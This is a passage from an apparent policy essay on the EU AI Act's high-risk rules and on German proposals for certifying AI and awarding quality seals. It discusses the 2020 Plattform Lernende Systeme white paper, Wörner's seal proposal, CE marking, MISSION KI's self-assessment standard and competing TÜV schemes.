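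The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still refers companies to a draft. The law firm Freshfields interprets the examples to mean that AI is high-risk when it materially influences decisions about individuals, such as whether they get a job or credit. Under that interpretation, software that only recommends a decision can also be high-risk.

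### What the final law took up

Some of the white paper's concerns reappear in the criteria that the Commission must consider when it adds a purpose to the list. The final criteria, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, include how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it. The draft had already mentioned whether people could opt out. The criteria omit market structure and connections to other systems, but they include a system's likely benefits, which can count against regulating it.

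The Act partly meets the experts' demand for complaint bodies. People and companies can complain to the market surveillance authority, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's May 2024 summary of the Act. Whether complaining will be as quick and easy as the experts wanted depends on the authorities. The Act also requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, so outsiders can find out about them. An emergency stop is still required only for high-risk systems.

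The experts got much less on liability, since the Act doesn't settle who pays for damage. The 2024 summary lists an AI liability directive as a separate part of the EU's digital strategy, but the directive was only a proposal, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024 to cover software, as predicted in the white paper. That helps people injured by a faulty product, but not a job applicant treated unfairly by software.

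The summary lists legal certainty, better protection of fundamental rights and regulatory sandboxes among the Act's benefits. It also suggests that stricter duties for the largest general-purpose models could give European makers of smaller ones a fair chance. The difficulties it lists include the cost for small and medium-sized firms and the risk that member states will apply the law differently. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the accompanying news item from Plattform Lernende Systeme, raises the concern that differing checks could distort competition.

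Besides excessive rules, the summary reports that critics think the police have too many exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification, and that they doubt computing power alone is a suitable measure of a general-purpose model's risk. The second criticism also shows a limit of the white paper, which came out a year before ChatGPT, because a general-purpose model has no single setting in which to judge its risk.

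Most of this is still untested. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk rules now start on the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

### Janal on the definition of AI

In the 2024 summary, Ruth Janal calls the Act a pioneer because it is the first attempt worldwide to ensure the safety of AI systems in advance. But like Wendehorst, she sees a difficulty in its definition of an AI system, which she finds complex. The definition is meant for systems that have some autonomy and don't work only by rules that humans wrote. Yet according to the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, it should also cover expert systems based on knowledge or rules. She expects the courts to decide the borderline cases.

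Software that decides welfare claims using a long list of hand-written rules could be such a case. The white paper would have left it out because it doesn't learn. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own criteria, since a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit suffers the same harm and has the same few options whether or not the software learned its rules from data. Zweig and Krafft's original scheme covered both kinds of software. The group chose a narrower scope because harm from learning systems is harder to foresee, but that justifies examining those systems more closely, not exempting the others.

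## Certification and a European quality seal

Certification is the only regulatory instrument that Wörner recommended by name. At a Plattform Lernende Systeme conference in Berlin on 14 June 2023, he supported certifying AI applications to control their potential risks, the Plattform reported. Applications that passed could receive a seal of approval, which would ensure quality and create trust. He also wanted the public to help shape AI, and warned against leaving its potential unused "out of sheer fear".

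The Plattform's report mentions no direct reply to the proposal, but other speakers proposed different remedies for the same worries. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted developers to address ethical questions while they build a system. More diverse teams, for example, could keep social prejudices out of it. This would complement certification, since testers find a prejudice only if they look for it. Sabine Döring, state secretary at the research ministry, wanted children and young people to learn more computer science and AI skills.

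A month earlier, in his statement on overregulation, Wörner had told acatech that in the best case, uniform European rules would lead to "a kind of quality seal 'AI made in Europe'". He didn't say who would award it, which systems could carry it or whether it would be voluntary. The AI Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so an American system can comply just as well as a German one. A "made in Europe" seal would therefore need an additional rule about origin, unless Wörner only meant "made to European standards".

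Before Wörner, the European Commission had proposed a label for AI systems that weren't high-risk, in its white paper of February 2020. Companies could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to meet the label's requirements. The German government supported the idea that June and wanted labels to expire unless companies renewed them. When the Commission prepared the AI Act, it considered a voluntary labelling scheme but chose binding rules for high-risk systems instead. For other systems, its draft only encouraged codes of conduct, so it didn't provide the label Wörner was hoping for.

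### How certification would work

The Plattform's experts had worked out the details before Wörner held office at either organisation. In the November 2020 white paper *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel distinguished seals from certification. Anyone can design and award a seal, and groups of manufacturers often do. Certification always involves an independent body, and a certificate usually expires. Wörner proposed combining the two in a seal that depends on an outside test.

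Most AI systems would need no certificate. The group wanted the strictness of the check to rise with criticality and gave examples:

| Example | Check |
| --- | --- |
| Spam filter, plagiarism detection | None required, though the maker may volunteer for one |
| Software that allocates university places | Certification by an accredited independent body |
| Credit scoring by companies with great market power | Certification by a state authority |
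| Self-driving cars on public roads | Official approval |
| Remote biometric identification | Possibly a ban or restrictions |

The examples in the second and third rows go further than the AI Act, which treats university admission and credit scoring as high-risk but lets the provider carry out the check itself.

Testers could examine the product, the process behind it, or both. Product testing covers the algorithm, the training data, the specification and the effects on people and the environment. Process testing covers how a company develops, introduces and maintains its systems. Heesen and her co-authors recommended testing the product, either alone or together with the process. They were sceptical about certifying individual developers, because there was disagreement over whether the benefit would justify the cost.

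Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

- transparency, with decisions that others can trace and clear responsibility for them
- safety and reliability
- no avoidable side effects on other systems, people or the environment
- equal treatment without discrimination
- protection of privacy
- self-determination, which includes knowing that an AI system is involved

The white paper breaks these down into questions for the tester. One question on discrimination is whether predictions are "well calibrated". If software predicts a 20 percent risk of default for a group of loan applicants, about 20 in every 100 of them should default. The tester can measure calibration, but it doesn't settle whether the software is fair. When default rates differ between two groups, a well-calibrated system can wrongly refuse a larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in the other.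 Someone has to decide which definition of fairness to use before the tester can measure it.

Companies could also meet voluntary criteria for a "certification plus", such as sustainability, ease of use and open interfaces. The group also made labelling a system's limits voluntary, which is surprising because buyers need this information to know what a certificate covers.

Organisations accredited by DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, would do the testing. The group suggested that the TÜV organisations, best known in Germany for inspecting cars, test functional safety and that the Federal Office for Information Security test IT security. Research institutes would help with difficult cases. In 2020, however, the existing organisations could not have done this work because they lacked test tools and often expertise, and hardly any AI standards were specific enough to test against.

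Malta already had a voluntary scheme, run by an authority it had set up under a 2018 law. A company sends the authority a "blueprint" describing the system's purpose, functions and limits. A licensed auditor checks that the system works as described and that a human can intervene if it fails. The authority then decides whether to grant the certificate, and rechecks the system periodically.

### When a system changes after the test

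A certificate describes a system at one moment, but some AI systems keep learning in use. The white paper therefore recommends testing systems before they go on the market and at regular intervals afterwards, like a car's roadworthiness inspection. The intervals could grow longer if nothing unusual happened, but a new test would be compulsory after a recall.

Testers could use a "freeze" procedure to find out what has changed, keeping a copy of the old version and comparing it with the current one. If a carmaker replaced only the lane-keeping assistant, testers might check only that part. The group recognized that this was risky, since a new component can cause unexpected problems in combination with the old ones.

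Jörn Müller-Quade, one of the lead authors, said in acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020) that companies sometimes stop improving IT systems because recertification costs too much. He thought a good AI certificate must stay valid regardless of technological progress. This is difficult to combine with regular retesting. Certifying a company's process instead of its product avoids this problem, because the process can stay the same while the product changes. But a process certificate is weaker evidence that the current product works.

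### CE marking and voluntary seals

Europe already has a compulsory mark, the letters "CE", with which the manufacturer of a toy or a machine declares that the product meets EU law. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024) explains to small and medium-sized firms that the AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general model for product rules. The provider of a high-risk system completes the conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, in digital form if the system is only software.

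| | CE marking under the AI Act | Voluntary seal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems | Any system, but mainly those below the high-risk threshold |
| Obligation | No sale or use without it | The company decides |
| Criteria | The Act's requirements | Whatever the organisation behind the seal chooses |
| Tester | Often the provider itself, otherwise a notified body | The company itself or an outside body, depending on the seal |
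| After a change | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Depends on the seal |

Neither mark necessarily involves an independent test. Nor does CE marking indicate especially good quality, since every lawful high-risk system must have it.

Under the Act, a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it in advance and documented it in the first assessment, so the system needs no new assessment. This saves money, but it works only if providers can foresee what their systems will learn.

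Ordinary chatbots are not high-risk under the Act and need no CE marking, so the mark does not cover the kind of AI that prompted the debate in 2023. The standards for high-risk systems were delayed and were not ready in early 2026. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published that February, was still a draft of the standard on how providers should manage quality.

### MISSION KI

On 15 May 2023, the day of Wörner's remark about a seal, Germany's digital minister Volker Wissing launched the initiative that later became MISSION KI, which acatech was to build up. The federal government provided 32 million euros to develop uniform tests for AI, support AI companies, and connect data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under common rules.

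Wörner commented on the launch in acatech's *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*. He wanted Germany and the EU to achieve "strategic sovereignty" by strengthening security, resilience and sustainability equally. He praised data spaces as infrastructure for the fair exchange of data and said the initiative would make trust possible. He didn't mention tests or a seal, but Manfred Rauhmeier, acatech's managing director, referred to trying out ways of testing AI.

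The seal became an official goal on 24 November 2023. In Mainz, the initiative presented a consortium that would develop and try out test standards and then define a voluntary quality label, according to acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023). Its members were:

- the AI Quality & Testing Hub
- CertifAI
- Fraunhofer IAIS, Wrobel's institute
- the consultancy PwC Germany
- the TÜV AI Lab
- VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, which also tests and certifies products

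The label was meant for systems outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, and acatech and the ministry commissioned the work, according to VDE's press release *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023).

Wörner was president of acatech, which helped build the tests he recommended. He spoke for certification in Berlin a month after acatech had taken on the project, so he had an interest in it. But the connection was public, and the Plattform had supported certification since 2020, well before the ministry funded any tests, so it would be wrong to conclude that he favoured certification because of the money. Still, acatech's support for certification is not independent evidence that such tests work.

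The partners presented their results in Berlin on 26 November 2025, five months after Wörner had left acatech. They had produced a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI and an online portal for applying it. A company can carry out the whole assessment itself. The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of AI tools, describes the procedure:

1. The company describes the system, its purpose and the setting in which it works.
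2. It decides how much protection the application needs on each point. In software that distributes electricity, for instance, discrimination matters little but operators must be able to understand the decisions. Reliability always counts.
3. It grades the system from A to D on specific, observable points in six areas: data, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and cybersecurity. It supports the grades with documents and technical tests.
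4. It combines the grades for each criterion and compares the result with the level of protection needed. Where the need is high, only an A will do.

A system passes only if it reaches the required level on every criterion, so an excellent result on reliability can't make up for a poor one on transparency. The result applies to one version of the system. It becomes invalid if the company changes the system's purpose or significantly modifies it, or if outside conditions change materially.

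The standard covers much of what the 2020 white paper called for, but using it doesn't amount to certification, because outside validation is optional. It is also unclear whether the planned label had appeared by early 2026. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a page advertising help with the assessment, promises customers a report on how far their system meets the requirements but doesn't mention a seal.

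### Objections and competing seals

The cost of testing is hardest on small companies. The 2020 white paper warned that certification could keep start-ups out of the market, and that competitors might switch to technologies that need no certificate. MISSION KI responded with a test that companies can run themselves using an open-source tool. In VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), project manager Nora Dörr argued that the standard particularly helps start-ups because it gives them practical guidance for developing and marketing their systems. VDE also expects companies to use the test results when they bid for public contracts. If public buyers begin to require these results, small suppliers will have little choice but to take the formally voluntary test.

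A seal can also suggest more than the underlying test shows. Passing the MISSION KI assessment means that the documented measures seem appropriate for the system's needs, but the standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk. A customer who sees only "passed" could easily take it to mean "safe", the false sense of security that Dabrock feared from risk grades. The detailed report gives a more accurate picture, but few consumers will read one. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems, since testers can't try every use. In September 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist* was still asking whether ChatGPT and similar systems would ever get a TÜV sticker.

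The origin label has also drawn criticism. *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe* considers whether trustworthy AI from Germany and Europe is a mark of distinction or a sales trick. It calls the aim legitimate but the narrative problematic, and finds shortcomings in putting it into practice. The history of "Made in Germany" suggests that a label reflects quality rather than creating it. Britain began requiring marks of origin in 1887 partly to discourage people from buying German goods, and "Made in Germany" became a recommendation only because the goods were good.

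Another objection is that a seal duplicates the law. This is a weak objection for low-risk systems because, as TÜV SÜD points out, the law doesn't require them to be tested. It is stronger for high-risk systems, because a private seal doesn't replace the conformity assessment and a company that wanted the seal would have to pay for both. The extra test would be most useful where the Act lets providers assess their own systems, as with software for university admissions.

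Seals can duplicate each other too. The white paper warned in 2020 that too many seals would confuse people and make each one less meaningful, and called for seals valid across Europe. Since then, TÜV SÜD has created a mark for low-risk AI, first for energy-saving automatic sliding doors and for driverless transport vehicles in warehouses and factories. In Austria, the research centre Know Center announced a "Trustworthy AI" seal in August 2026, with independent testing by experts (APA-OTS's *Pressekonferenz* (2026)).

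Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that the TÜV organisations plan to start a joint certification programme in 2027. They will offer three tests, and their pilot users included a software company and the police of Baden-Württemberg. Because the testers are independent of the companies they test, the programme is closer to what Wörner recommended in Berlin than the MISSION KI self-assessment is. But it comes from German testing organisations rather than from common European rules.
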